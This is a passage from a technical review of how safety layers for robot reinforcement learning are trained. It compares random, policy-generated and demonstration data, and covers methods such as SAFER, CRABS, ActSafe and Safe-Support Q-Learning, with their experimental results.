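With real machines, a person can choose which failures occur and keep them mild. Cao and colleagues steered a robot arm by hand through 200 trajectories in a marked area 25 centimetres square. The arm touched an obstacle in 50 of them and still reached its target in 40 of those 50. Low-speed contacts like these do little damage, and including both successes and failures after contact keeps the model from learning to treat every contact as a failure of the task.

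A person's mistakes may still differ from the robot's. On three new tasks, with differently shaped objects or more obstacles, the arm hit something in 50 to 60 percent of tests before practising on those tasks and in 20 to 30 percent afterwards. The failures collected beforehand had not covered the new obstacles, so the robot had further collisions while learning about them.

A collector can record real failures without causing damage by setting a limit short of the real one, counting any crossing as a violation and ending the run there. Thananjeyan and colleagues did this in a second experiment on the surgical robot, where they replaced the physical obstacles with an invisible forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than the methods they compared it with. Similarly, in their Object Extraction task, a block counts as toppled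 once it tilts by 15 degrees.

Stopping or turning the robot before it reaches a wall reduces the floor area it can use. In the walled room, suppose a supervisor can cut the motors and the robot then stops within 10 centimetres. Setting the limit 10 centimetres from each wall leaves 81 percent of the floor. If the supervisor can only steer, a robot heading straight for the wall needs 80 centimetres to turn away, and limits set at that distance leave 4 percent. The log also contains no evidence of whether touching the wall would have done any harm.

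Early stopping suits dangers that sensors can detect in advance from measurements such as distance, tilt or temperature. It is less useful for a dropped glass, where the first clear sign of failure may be that the glass has left the gripper. Rollouts from partially trained policies supply failures that look more like those of the task policy, but whoever collects them still has to choose one of these ways to deal with the failures. Other methods try to train a layer with almost no violations at all.

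### Judging actions and copying them

The value of recorded failures depends on how the model uses them. Suppose a log contains 100 visits to the same state, with a safe action on 70 of them and an unsafe one on 30. A critic learns that the unsafe action is dangerous, while a model trained to copy the log learns to take that action 30 percent of the time in that state.

*SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) tested both uses on simulated grasping tasks inspired by the game Operation. A robot arm has to lift an object out of a container without touching the container. A scripted controller with random noise produced trajectories totalling a million steps, and Slack and colleagues labelled every step for safety and for whether the attempt succeeded.

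They compared their method with PARROT, an earlier method that learns which actions are likely in each state from recorded behaviour. A reinforcement learning agent then learns new tasks faster, because it mostly tries likely actions. PARROT can only make recorded actions more likely, so Slack and colleagues trained it on safe, successful data. SAFER also uses the unsafe actions. Its training objective contains

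log p(safe action) − λ log p(unsafe action),

which rewards the model for making safe actions likely and unsafe ones unlikely. The constant λ sets how strongly the unsafe examples count. SAFER also has a "safety variable", a short summary of recent camera images that can hold information such as where the container is.

The agents then learned six of the harder tasks for 50,000 steps each. The table gives the average number of safety violations. The middle column shows SAFER without the unsafe examples.

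| Task | PARROT | SAFER without unsafe examples | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,332 | 5,929 | 610 |
| 2 | 307 | 1,576 | 51 |
| 3 | 13 | 1,039 | 10 |
| 4 | 541 | 5,056 | 455 |
| 5 | 2,414 | 2,796 | 1,707 |
| 6 | 932 | 2,085 | 7 |

Adding the unsafe examples reduced violations on all six tasks, and SAFER also had the highest success rate on each. Its advantage over PARROT on tasks 3 and 4 is small compared with the variation between runs. The unsafe examples were not enough by themselves. Without the safety variable, SAFER succeeded less than 10 percent of the time on the two tasks tested and had many violations.

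Slack and colleagues then also gave PARROT the unsafe steps from successful attempts. Its success rates fell and its violations rose. The robot got the object out in these attempts, but PARROT had no way to learn that touching the container was a mistake.

Removing the failures from the data doesn't make an imitator safe either. Trained only on safe data, PARROT still gave a high likelihood to many unsafe actions, because it had no basis for rating actions that weren't in the data. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) similarly notes that policies that imitate a safe dataset can give some probability to behaviour outside it, so their rollouts aren't guaranteed to be safe.

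SAFER shapes the actions that a policy tries, so it isn't a safety layer in the sense used here. But many safety layers contain both kinds of model, a critic that judges actions and a fallback that may have learned by copying a human driver. The deliberate crashes should go in the critic's training data but not the fallback's, which needs the runs where the driver got into trouble and recovered.

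## How do random data, policy data and mixtures compare?

Few experiments vary only the source of a safety layer's training data. The clearest one compares two kinds of random data. Several other studies mix random data with data from a trained policy, but most report only the mixture they chose.

### Uniform states and states near upright

Zhou and colleagues ran their comparison on the three-link pendulum, whose state is three joint angles and three angular velocities. The task policy had to move the pendulum's tip round a small circle without letting the lowest link hit the ground. When the safety layer predicted that a state was unsafe, a corrective controller took over and tried to bring the pendulum back upright. That ended the attempt at the task, and a new one began.

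Three safety layers each learned from 1,000 labelled states. The first layer's states came from a uniform distribution over the whole state space. The second layer's states were new samples from a normal distribution, fitted to the states a simulated pendulum visited when it started upright and took random actions. The third layer's data contained 500 states of each kind. Each state's label came from simulating the corrective controller from that state.

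They also deliberately made the simulator slightly inaccurate. In the mildest test, two links of the "real" pendulum, which was also simulated, were 10 percent heavier than in the simulator. The table gives that test's results, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training states | Interventions that ended in recovery | Final task policy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.7% | Lower reward |
| Half and half | 91.0% | Satisfactory |
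| Normal distribution | 80.8% | Satisfactory |

Recovery rates fell when the links were 1.5 or 4 times as heavy as assumed. The layer trained on uniform data handled these errors best, but the policy trained with that layer in place again ended with a lower reward.

The recovery rates count only the times when the layer stepped in, so a layer can raise its rate by stepping in early, while recovery is still easy. Even so, the difference is large, with 0.3 percent of interventions failing for uniform data and 19.2 percent for the normal distribution. The layer trained on uniform data would have to step in 64 times as often to have as many failed recoveries.

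Uniform data made the layer cautious because they contained few safe examples. The layer classifies a new state based on similar labelled states. Suppose the controller can recover from states within half the range of each of the six variables. A uniform draw has a (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 chance of landing in that region, so 1,000 draws include about 16 safe states. Spread through the region, these are roughly 60 percent of its width apart. Many safe states therefore have an unsafe example about as close as the nearest safe one, and the layer tends to label them unsafe. Most draws from the normal distribution are near upright, where recovery usually works, so the layer has plenty of safe examples and restricts the policy less.

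The recovery rates also show how accurate the layers' estimates were. Each layer stepped in when it estimated the chance of recovery at below 80 percent, so if the estimates are right and the layer steps in just below that threshold, about 80 percent of recoveries should succeed. With data from the normal distribution, 80.8 percent did. The layer trained on uniform data underestimated the chance of recovery, stepping in at states where recovery almost always worked. This caused its better safety record, which therefore doesn't show that it located the boundary more precisely. A layer trained on the normal distribution might achieve a similar record with a higher threshold, but Zhou and colleagues used the same threshold throughout.

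None of these data came from a trained policy. A task policy learned behind each layer, but the states it visited were never added to the training sets. Random actions still covered those states well because the task kept the pendulum near its upright starting position. The three links total 3 metres in length, and the circle lies between heights of 2.4 and 3 metres. On a task that took the pendulum further from upright, data from the normal distribution would have had the same gaps as any other log of random actions.

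Zhou and colleagues suggest using mostly uniform states when avoiding failures matters most, and mostly states from the normal distribution when the simulator is accurate or a failed recovery does little harm.

### Adding random failures to a replay buffer

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used data from a policy in training. Its method, DEA-RRL, builds on Recovery RL, but its safety critic estimates the risk of an action assuming the recovery policy will act next. The critic and recovery policy learn from a fixed dataset and don't change afterwards.

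The dataset had two million transitions. Half came from the replay buffer of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which was trained on the task without any safety constraint. Zhang and colleagues collected the other half using random actions because the failures in the buffer tended to be similar.

They don't explain the resemblance, but it may come from the tasks, in which a robot has to drive to a goal without entering hazardous areas. A robot whose policy has learned to head for the goal will mostly enter the hazards on its way, and from the same side, while a robot that moves at random can enter them from other directions.

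They also kept only the last 100 transitions before each violation. Earlier steps contain little information about risk. With a discount of 0.95, a violation certain to happen 100 steps later has a value of only 0.006. The cut makes violations more common in the data. The data include at least 20,000 violations if the two million transitions were counted after the cut, but the paper doesn't say whether they were. Taken literally, the rule would remove every run without a violation, but the paper says elsewhere that the data include safe trajectories.

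During training in five simulated navigation tasks, task policies that used the resulting layer had between 86 and 786 violations per task, while SAC without a layer had between 1,642 and 31,450.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the finished layer to policies that had been trained without it, some with SAC and others with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns entirely from recorded data. The table gives the violation rate over 500 test episodes. An episode ended as soon as a violation occurred.

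| Task | SAC alone | SAC with layer | IQL alone | IQL with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 4.3% | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| DynamicEnv | 51.9% | 3.2% | 56.5% | 7.8% |
| PointGoal1 | 75.3% | 0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| CarGoal1 | 73.0% | 2.8% | 94.0% | 11.6% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 90.8% | 0.2% | 83.8% | 0% |

On three tasks, the IQL policy still committed more violations than the SAC policy when the layer was used. Half the layer's training data came from SAC, so the layer may have been more accurate in the states SAC usually visits. But the IQL policies were also more dangerous without the layer on those tasks, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation. On DoggoGoal1, the layer prevented nearly all violations by replacing 78 percent of the SAC policy's actions and 85 percent of the IQL policy's.

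These results show that a layer trained on the mixture can work, but not that the mixture was better than either half, because Zhang and colleagues never trained it on just the buffer or just the random data.

### When random data hurt the recovery policy

Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about random data in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*. They trained a simulated robot arm to reach for, lift, push or slide objects to a chosen place without touching an obstacle. Their method, RbSL, has a task policy, a recovery policy and a critic that decides which of them acts. All three learn only from recorded data.

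They recorded two million transitions from a uniformly random policy and two million from an expert, a trained policy with random noise added to its actions. They report that the recovery policy was so sensitive to the random data that it couldn't learn safe actions effectively.

They therefore removed from the training data every trajectory that never reached the goal, which eliminated most of the random ones. Then they removed some of the trajectories that never entered the forbidden zone around the obstacle, because these contain little information about recovery. The remaining data had a higher share of trajectories in which the arm entered the zone and still reached its goal.

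The recovery policy has a different job in each study. In DEA-RRL, an episode ends at the first violation, so the recovery policy only has to keep the risk low. A random crash is useful there because it shows which actions lead to a violation. In RbSL, an episode continues after a violation, and the recovery policy has to move the arm out of the forbidden zone and on towards the goal. Cao and colleagues cancel the penalty for the last step inside the zone so that the policy learns to leave. The policy needs examples in which the arm enters the zone, leaves it and reaches the goal, and random movements rarely produce them.

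RbSL trains its critic on the same filtered data as the recovery policy, so the critic also gets few random failures. Cao and colleagues don't test whether more of these failures would have improved the critic. They observed the harm from random data to the recovery policy while developing the method, but they didn't measure it by comparing the policy with and without the filters.

The experiments vary the proportions of expert and random data in the whole dataset. The table shows results for the sliding task, which was the hardest. "Cost" measures how much time the arm or the object spends in the forbidden zone per episode. GCSL is a simpler method that imitates recorded actions and has no safety mechanism.

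| Expert data | RbSL success | RbSL cost | GCSL success | GCSL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.6% | 0.36 | 33.6% | 2.48 |
| 50% | 45.9% | 0.77 | 15.3% | 2.81 |
| 20% | 28.6% | 1.21 | 5.0% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 24.3% | 1.75 | 2.0% | 0.85 |

As the share of random data rose to 90 percent, the cost of RbSL rose almost fivefold and its success rate fell by more than half. But if the total amount of data stayed the same, the last row of the table also had only a tenth as much expert data as the first, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from adding random data and how much from losing expert data. A cleaner test would keep the expert data fixed and add random data to it.

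GCSL had its lowest cost with 90 percent random data, but it succeeded in only 2 percent of episodes. An arm that imitates random movements rarely pushes the object far enough to reach the obstacle.

In FOSP, by contrast, random trajectories lowered costs when mixed with safe data, which contained no violations of their own.

### Scripted and learned demonstrations

A trained policy can also replace a hand-written controller as the source of the data. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, tested this and measured how many demonstrations an agent needs. Their agent plans five steps ahead with a learned model of its surroundings and rejects plans that it expects to violate a constraint, so it has no separate safety layer. Each plan must also end in or near the "safe set", the states that successful runs have passed through.

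Quessy and colleagues used three simulated navigation tasks with camera images as input. Some demonstrations reached the goal, and others hit an obstacle on purpose. In the first task, a robot had to drive round a block, and it needed at least 125 demonstrations to learn to reach its goal. In the second, a robot had to go through a narrow passage between two chambers, and it needed at least 50. In the third, a robot again had to drive round a block, but it controlled its acceleration instead of its velocity. It did not learn to do this reliably with any number of demonstrations they tried.

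With too few demonstrations, the agent ended up staying at its starting point because of how it learns the safe set. A neural network learns to give a score of 1 to every state on a successful run, 0.3 to a state one step away from such a run and 0.09 to a state two steps away. A plan must end in a state with a score of at least 0.2, so if the network fits these targets exactly, a plan can end at most one step outside the states on earlier successful runs. An agent with few demonstrations often fails to reach the goal, and its failed runs join the training data. The network then lowers its scores for the states on those runs, which shrinks the safe set and leaves the agent fewer places to go. Zhou and colleagues found the same caution with uniform data, but here it grows during learning.

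Quessy and colleagues reduced the problem with optimistic forgetting, which deletes recent episodes when the agent has been doing badly. This cut the number of demonstrations needed for the first task from 125 to 25. With 125 demonstrations, the robot that controlled its acceleration also learned to reach the goal. Deleting failed episodes could be risky for a safety critic, though, because they may contain violations needed to train the critic.

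They then compared three sources of demonstrations on the first task, using the robot's position instead of images. Each dataset had 200 demonstrations, half of each kind.

| Dataset | Runs that reach the goal | Runs that hit the block |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Hand-written controller | Hand-written controller |
| Semi-supervised | Policy trained with SAC | Hand-written controller |
| Unsupervised | Policy trained to show four distinct behaviours | The same policy, started from random positions |

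The agent learned fastest from the scripted data. The trained policies reached the goal but had trouble stopping there, so agents that learned from them took longer to identify the goal precisely. But after 50 episodes of practice, the agent that had started with unsupervised data had a larger safe set than the one that had started with scripted data. Quessy and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the demonstrations and argue that it makes exploration safer. They report rewards and maps of what each agent had learned, but no violation counts, so the safety claim remains untested.

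The label "unsupervised" is also somewhat loose, because the policy's reward depended on its distance from the goal, and it needed a bonus for arriving and a penalty for hitting the block to keep it from getting stuck there. The datasets were equal in size, but the SAC policy and the unsupervised policy each took four million steps to train, while the scripted controller needed no training. On the task with controlled acceleration, the unsupervised method never produced useful runs to the goal in a reasonable time.

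### Training data for image-based filters

Recent filters that work from camera images rely heavily on random actions. *AnySafe* extends the method of Nakamura and colleagues by letting a user show the filter a picture of what to avoid, instead of specifying the danger before training.

| Filter | Task | Recorded trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Simulated car | 2,000 with random actions |
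| *AnySafe* | Simulated car | 4,000 with random actions |
| *AnySafe* | Real arm sweeping objects with a brush | 1,000 with random actions, 300 under human control |

Random actions suit the simulated car because it can hardly avoid the obstacle. In the version by Nakamura and colleagues, the obstacle covers about 20 percent of a 2-by-2-metre floor, and the car always drives at full speed, for up to 5 metres per trajectory. Hitting the obstacle doesn't end the run, so the data include the car before, during and after a collision. The filter they trained on these data identified safe and unsafe states with an F₁ score of 0.984. F₁ combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

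The *AnySafe* car drives in a room 3 metres square, and any spot in it can become the forbidden area. Its filter scored 0.971, averaged over 50 forbidden areas. When its fallback policy drove from 250 truly safe starting points, it avoided failure in 92.4 percent of runs. A comparable filter with direct access to the car's position and the true equations of motion reached 98.8 percent. Errors in the learned world model probably explain some of that gap, but the experiment doesn't show whether different training data would have reduced them.

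*AnySafe* also tests the effect of variety in the dangers used for training, rather than in the driving data. The standard filter was trained to avoid the contents of any recorded image. Another version was trained with only nine representative examples and, in use, replaced the user's picture with the nearest of the nine. It wrongly passed 22.1 percent of unsafe states, compared with 8.2 percent for the standard filter. Both versions used the same world model and random trajectories, so broad driving data weren't enough when the filter was trained on only a few kinds of failure.

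For the real arm, most trajectories were still random, but a person controlled the arm in 23 percent. *AnySafe* doesn't report how the filter would have performed without the human-controlled runs. They probably matter because, to sweep an object, the brush has to get behind it and keep pushing in one direction. Random movements can show what happens when the brush nudges an object, but they will seldom sweep it across the table.

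Nakamura and colleagues likewise recommend training the world model on a mixture of successful runs, random exploration and unsafe demonstrations. But even a varied dataset can miss hazards. Seo and colleagues give the example of a robot pulling blocks from a Jenga tower, where the training data leave out most of the ways the tower can fall.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies uses equal budgets to train the same safety layer on random actions and on rollouts from a partially trained policy. Dyna-SAuR collected its first Walker data with a partially trained policy but didn't try another source. The DOOM experiment compared random actions with a trained agent, but it measured the quality of predicted images.

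Zhang and colleagues came close. They had a million transitions from a policy in training and a million from random actions, and could have trained the layer on each million separately and then on half a million of each. A fuller experiment would train one design of safety layer on four datasets:

- random actions from the ordinary starting states
- random actions from many different starting states
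- rollouts from several checkpoints of a partially trained policy, with noise added
- half random actions from varied starting states and half rollouts from the checkpoints

The second dataset matters because varied starting states might provide much of the benefit of collecting data with a policy. Without it, better results from the checkpoint data could simply mean that the random actions had started from too few states.

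An equal budget can mean the same number of recorded steps in each dataset or the same total number of steps, including those used to train the policy. If every dataset has a million recorded steps, the comparison shows which data are more informative. But if the policy needs 500,000 steps of training before it can supply rollouts, a fair comparison of total steps should give the random collector 500,000 extra steps or add the policy's training steps to its dataset. The experiment should also report the number of violations in each dataset. One source might give better results only because it contains more violations, and on a real machine each violation can do damage.

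A fair comparison would need a separate threshold for each layer. With the same threshold in the pendulum experiment, the layer trained on uniform data had a better recovery rate because it intervened too early. Researchers could instead set each threshold so that every layer blocks, say, 5 percent of the safe actions in the same held-out rollouts, then compare how many dangerous actions each layer allows.

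The test should use the finished task policy, since that is what the layer will check. It should also include a policy for a different task in the same environment, where data from the original policy may be a poor match. If one layer leaves violations in 2 percent of episodes and another in 4 percent, detecting the difference with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level takes about 1,100 test episodes per layer. The researchers would also have to repeat the data collection and training several times, because two layers trained on the same kind of data can differ by chance.

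Finally, the experiment needs at least two tasks. In one, the danger should be close to the starting point, as it is for the simulated car, so random actions will probably do well. In the other, the danger should appear only after the robot has completed several stages, like the spill in the kitchen example. If random actions from varied starting states worked as well as checkpoints on that task too, there would be little reason to train a policy just to collect data.

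## Can a safety layer be trained with few or no violations?

Every dataset in that experiment would contain violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but not for a surgical robot working on a patient. Some researchers try to avoid unsafe rollouts altogether. Luo and Ma, in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), argue that an algorithm can't avoid them if it learns about danger only from costs recorded after a violation. Training without violations needs another source of knowledge, such as a written definition of failure, labels from a person, or demonstrations by someone who already knows how to stay safe.

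### Starting from a safe policy

CRABS, the method of Luo and Ma, starts with a policy that is safe but useless. In the walled room, the robot could drive in its tightest circle, 1.6 metres across, in the middle of the floor. It would never touch a wall, but it would never reach the charging dock. CRABS then repeatedly collects data near the current policy, learns a model of the dynamics, works out which states the policy is safe in, and improves the policy without letting it leave those states.

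To work out where the policy is safe, CRABS learns a barrier certificate. This is a function h that gives every state a number and meets three requirements:

- h is at least zero in the starting state.
- h is negative in every failure state.
- From any state where h is at least zero, the policy leads only to states where h is at least zero.

A policy with such a certificate never fails, because it starts where h is at least zero and never leaves that region, which contains no failures.

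Suppose we try h = distance to the nearest wall minus 1 centimetre. This is positive in the middle of the room and negative at the walls, but it breaks the last requirement. When the robot is 3 centimetres from a wall and facing it, h is 2, but its next 5-centimetre step takes it into the wall. Training has to lower h below zero in that state. The states 5 centimetres further back then break the requirement, because they lead to a state where h is now negative. Training has to lower h there too, and this continues until h is negative in every state from which the policy would hit the wall.

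Luo and Ma build the other two requirements into the formula,

h(s) = 1 − ln(1 + exp(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s).

Here s₀ is the starting state and f is a neural network. B is a handwritten function that is close to 0 in ordinary safe states and above 1 in failure states. At s₀, h is about 1 − ln 2, or 0.31, whatever the network has learned. In a failure state, B alone makes h negative.

Training then alternates between searching for states that break the last requirement and adjusting f so that those states meet it. The search keeps a set of candidate states and moves them at random, with a drift towards states whose predicted successors have the lowest h. The random movement keeps the candidates varied, whereas separate runs of plain gradient steps, though simpler, tend to end at the same bad state. Each round starts with the previous round's candidates because h changes only slightly between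 rounds.

During data collection, the certificate works like a safety layer. A noisy version of the policy proposes several actions, and the robot takes one that the model predicts will keep it in the certified region. If none qualifies, the robot follows the certified policy.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks with two to four state variables, three of which reward the agent for going close to the safety limit. In one, a cart earns more the further it moves from the centre, but it must not pass 0.9 on either side or let its pole lean more than about 11 degrees. CRABS had no violations in any of its four runs on each task. The other methods, which included Recovery RL, often had hundreds. Recovery RL also received 40,000 steps of mixed safe and unsafe data, and the violations in that data didn't count towards its total. CRABS earned reasonable rewards, though a learner without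 a safety mechanism earned more on the two cart tasks.

The guarantee requires deterministic dynamics, a safe starting policy, and a user who can say which states are failures. The search must also find the worst states, but it can get stuck on less serious ones. The model must be calibrated, meaning that the range of next states it predicts always contains the true one. CRABS only approximates calibration, by training several networks and treating their predictions as the range. Luo and Ma kept the tasks small because a good model of a larger system would need much more data.

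### Exploring the unknown within a budget

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) certifies whole policies rather than states. It starts with at least one policy known to be safe. It then runs the certified policy that is expected to pass through the states where its model is most uncertain. The new data reduce the uncertainty, which allows it to certify more policies. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and searches for the certified policy with the highest reward.

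The rule for accepting a policy is

worst-case cost of a known safe policy + distance to the new policy ≤ budget.

The worst case covers every model that fits the data, and the distance limits how much changing the policy could add to the cost. If the budget is 0.10 and the safe policy's worst-case cost is 0.04, ActSafe can accept policies up to 0.06 away from that policy. If more data lower the worst case to 0.01, it can accept policies up to 0.09 away.

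With high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. This is weaker than a guarantee of no violations. If each collision costs 1, a policy that collides on average once in ten episodes satisfies a budget of 0.10.

The proof assumes a known cost function, smooth dynamics and costs, and normally distributed noise. It also assumes that a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, can represent the dynamics with limited complexity. A further result shows that ActSafe finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach. The number of exploratory episodes this requires grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

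With Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that relied on the model's average prediction incurred safety costs but ended with a higher reward.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with several neural networks and accept a policy only if every network predicts that its cost will stay within budget. Newly initialised networks cannot yet predict safety, so the agent first collects 200,000 steps, less than 5 percent of the total data, without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. After this warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the methods it was compared with. However, a strict ban on unsafe rollouts would rule out the warm-up. As and colleagues expect it to be supervised in real applications.

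In one experiment on a cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, uniformly random exploration was unsafe and didn't produce a good enough model, while ActSafe learned the task.

### Marking a few examples by hand

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, accept some failures and try to reduce their number. They train a safety critic to overestimate risk. Besides fitting the critic to recorded outcomes, training raises its risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the replay buffer. An action that the policy would choose but that isn't in the buffer therefore gets a higher risk estimate than it would from fitting the outcomes alone.

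The agent draws actions from its policy until the critic's estimate of an action's chance of failure is below a threshold. If the critic overestimates this chance too much, no action passes and the agent stops. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore limit the search to 100 draws, after which the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate. This keeps the agent moving, but it sometimes takes actions above the threshold. Even with a permitted failure rate of zero, the agent failed quite often early in training because the critic was still inaccurate.

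Bharadhwaj and colleagues added 1,000 labelled transitions to the replay buffer before training to give the critic a better start. The task was to drive a simulated car to a goal past several traps, and the labels recorded whether the car was inside a trap. All the methods tested failed less often with these examples, and the conservative critic benefited most. The improvement is shown in learning curves, without a number.

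The labels contained more information than the failure flag. The car has a health counter that starts at 25 and loses a point for every step in a trap, and the episode counts as a failure only when the counter reaches zero. A transition marked "unsafe" could therefore show the car in a trap long before it failed. Such labels are useful because a person can mark these states without waiting for an accident. Because it used these labels, the experiment doesn't show what 1,000 examples with ordinary failure flags would have achieved.

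Hand-labelling works only if the labeller can recognise danger. Marking traps on a map is easy, but judging whether a robot in mid-stride can still recover is much harder.

### Learning from safe data alone

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (April 2026) allows no unsafe states in training. It collects data with a behaviour policy that stays in a safe region, or uses a dataset of safe runs. The behaviour policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the learner to find improvements.

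Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimates of future reward using the highest-valued action in the next state, which may be an action that nobody has tried. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* replaces that maximum with

λ ln Σ π_b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ),

where π_b(a) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a, and λ sets how strongly the method favours familiar actions. A small extra probability for every action keeps π_b above zero.

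The method discourages unfamiliar actions but doesn't forbid them. Suppose the behaviour policy takes a familiar action 99 percent of the time and an unfamiliar one 1 percent. The familiar action has a value of 1, and the network wrongly gives the unfamiliar one a value of 3. Ordinary Q-learning would use 3. With λ = 1, the formula gives 1.06, and the final policy takes the unfamiliar action 7 percent of the time. With λ = 0.25, it gives 1.86, and the policy takes the unfamiliar action 97 percent of the time.

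The paper tests the method on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid with holes, and on balancing a pole on a cart. In FrozenLake, the method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning from the same safe data. But FrozenLake is an easy test of learning without failures. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing for falling into a hole, so the starting value of zero is already correct for the holes it never enters. Designing the behaviour policy by hand also required knowing where the holes were.

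In the cart task, a pole angle above 9 degrees counted as unsafe. The method's policies usually had fewer unsafe episodes than other methods' policies with similar returns. When the cart could apply any force within a range and the behaviour policy had to be learned from a dataset, the method imitated that policy poorly and became overcautious.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* trains a task policy rather than a separate filter. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, build a filter from safe demonstrations, using camera images. The filter needs examples of unsafe states, so they make substitutes in three steps:

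1. Train a network to estimate how likely a demonstrator is to take each action in a given state.
2. Draw random actions in the demonstrated states and keep the unlikely ones.
3. Use a learned dynamics model to predict the state one step after each unlikely action, and label that state unsafe.

The filter then learns a barrier function that is positive in demonstrated states and negative in the substitutes. Another training term encourages the filter to allow every demonstrated action. In two simulated tasks, Castañeda and colleagues found that the filter kept the system closer to the demonstrations and made it safer. Training only encourages the barrier conditions, so they may not hold everywhere.

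The demonstrations must also exclude states from which failure is already unavoidable. The substitutes are guesses and can be wrong. If every demonstrator in the walled room turned left on approaching a wall, the method would label the results of turning right as unsafe, even though turning right works equally well.

### Measuring what the model doesn't know

Seo and colleagues combine a learned safety value with a measure of uncertainty. Their filter rejects an action if its networks' predictions of the result differ too much or if the predicted next state has a low safety value. During training, a state where the predictions differ too much receives the same kind of penalty as a failure. The filter therefore learns to turn the robot back before it reaches unfamiliar states.

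As in Dyna-SAuR, disagreement between the networks shows where data are scarce, because they start from different random weights and their outputs converge only with enough data.

Disagreement among the networks measures uncertainty due to missing data, not chance in the world itself. If a robot has crossed a wet floor thousands of times and slipped on a tenth of them, the networks can all predict a risk close to 10 percent. The uncertainty is then low even though the floor is dangerous, so a filter needs a separate estimate of risk.

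Networks can also make similar errors, since they are trained on the same data and usually share a design. Suppose three of them predict that a braking robot will stop 12, 13 and 15 centimetres from a wall. A cautious filter uses the lowest prediction, 12. If all the training data came from dry floors and this floor is oily, the robot may still slide into the wall. Luo and Ma describe calibration under such changes as an open problem.

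A Gaussian process makes its assumptions explicit, but they can still be wrong. In a common version, a single exact measurement leaves an uncertainty of

σ = √(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²))

at distance r, where σ = 1 means that the measurement gives no information. The length ℓ sets how far one measurement is informative. Suppose an oil patch begins 10 centimetres from the nearest measurement. If the engineer has set ℓ to 1 metre, σ is 0.10 and the model is nearly certain that the floor there is dry. If ℓ is 10 centimetres, σ is 0.80. The data are the same in both cases.

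### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different things

A filter trained only on safe data can measure how unusual a situation is, but the data don't show which unusual situations are dangerous. If a warehouse repaints its floor, the networks may disagree about the new images, and the filter may stop a robot that is in no danger. If someone installs a clean glass door, the camera may show an open corridor like those in the training data, so the networks agree and the filter lets the robot drive into the glass.

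The all-safe agent in FOSP made the second kind of mistake when it drove through hazards that its model predicted were safe. A filter that rejects unfamiliar states would have stopped it only if the hazards looked unfamiliar.

The objection is weaker when someone can define failure in advance. The user of CRABS specifies where the failures are, so the robot doesn't need to hit a wall to learn that walls are dangerous. CRABS only needs to learn how the robot moves, and it can learn this in the middle of a room because the robot moves in much the same way near a wall. This doesn't help if a glass door is missing from the map, or if a gripper's owner can't say in advance how much force will crack an egg.

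### Relaxing caution as safe data accumulate

Defenders of safe-only training can reply that the filter doesn't have to stay overcautious. In CRABS, a more accurate model predicts a narrower range of next states, so more states meet the last requirement for a certificate. Another training term adds a penalty when the new certificate rejects states that the previous one accepted. On the moving-cart task, the certified region grew steadily over 15 rounds, and the policy moved further from the centre as the region grew.

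The growth depends on data about the edge of the permitted region, and a robot that only repeats a rewarding safe route collects little of it. On three navigation tasks with sparse rewards, As and colleagues compared ActSafe with a version that pursued only the task reward. ActSafe did much better on all three and exceeded the safety limit only once. Castañeda and colleagues' filter has no exploration stage, so someone would have to supply new demonstrations to widen what it allows.

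Small extensions can't reach every safe policy. Suppose a legged robot can either stop at a ditch or step across it, but falls in if it takes a shorter step. If the ditch is wide, every small change to the stopping policy that gets the robot closer to crossing also makes it fall. ActSafe's acceptance rule would then never reach the policy that crosses safely. ActSafe's proof therefore compares the result only with the best policy that safe extensions can reach.

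Ruling out rare failures also takes a lot of safe data. If a manoeuvre fails once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 61 percent chance that 500 attempts will all succeed. Those attempts would then contain no failures to make networks trained on them disagree, and a filter that relied on the networks' agreement would treat the manoeuvre as safe. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, under the conditions in which the robot will work.

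## What changes once the safety layer is running?

Once the safety layer is running, it replaces some of the task policy's actions. The robot therefore visits different states, and the log no longer shows what the replaced actions would have done.

### The robot goes to different places

Suppose an engineer trained the layer for the walled room on rollouts from a partially trained policy that often drove straight into walls. The log contains thousands of head-on approaches, including the last 80 centimetres before the wall, where a crash was already unavoidable. It contains few runs close alongside a wall, because the policy usually turned early or crashed.

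With a good safety layer on, the robot never gets within 80 centimetres of a wall while facing it squarely. The layer turns the robot away at the last safe moment, and by the time the robot is parallel to the wall, only a few centimetres separate them. At 4 centimetres, turning towards the wall for four steps (a fifth of a second) makes a collision unavoidable. If the task policy keeps proposing to turn back towards the wall, the robot can spend the rest of the episode close to the wall, with the layer correcting it every few steps.

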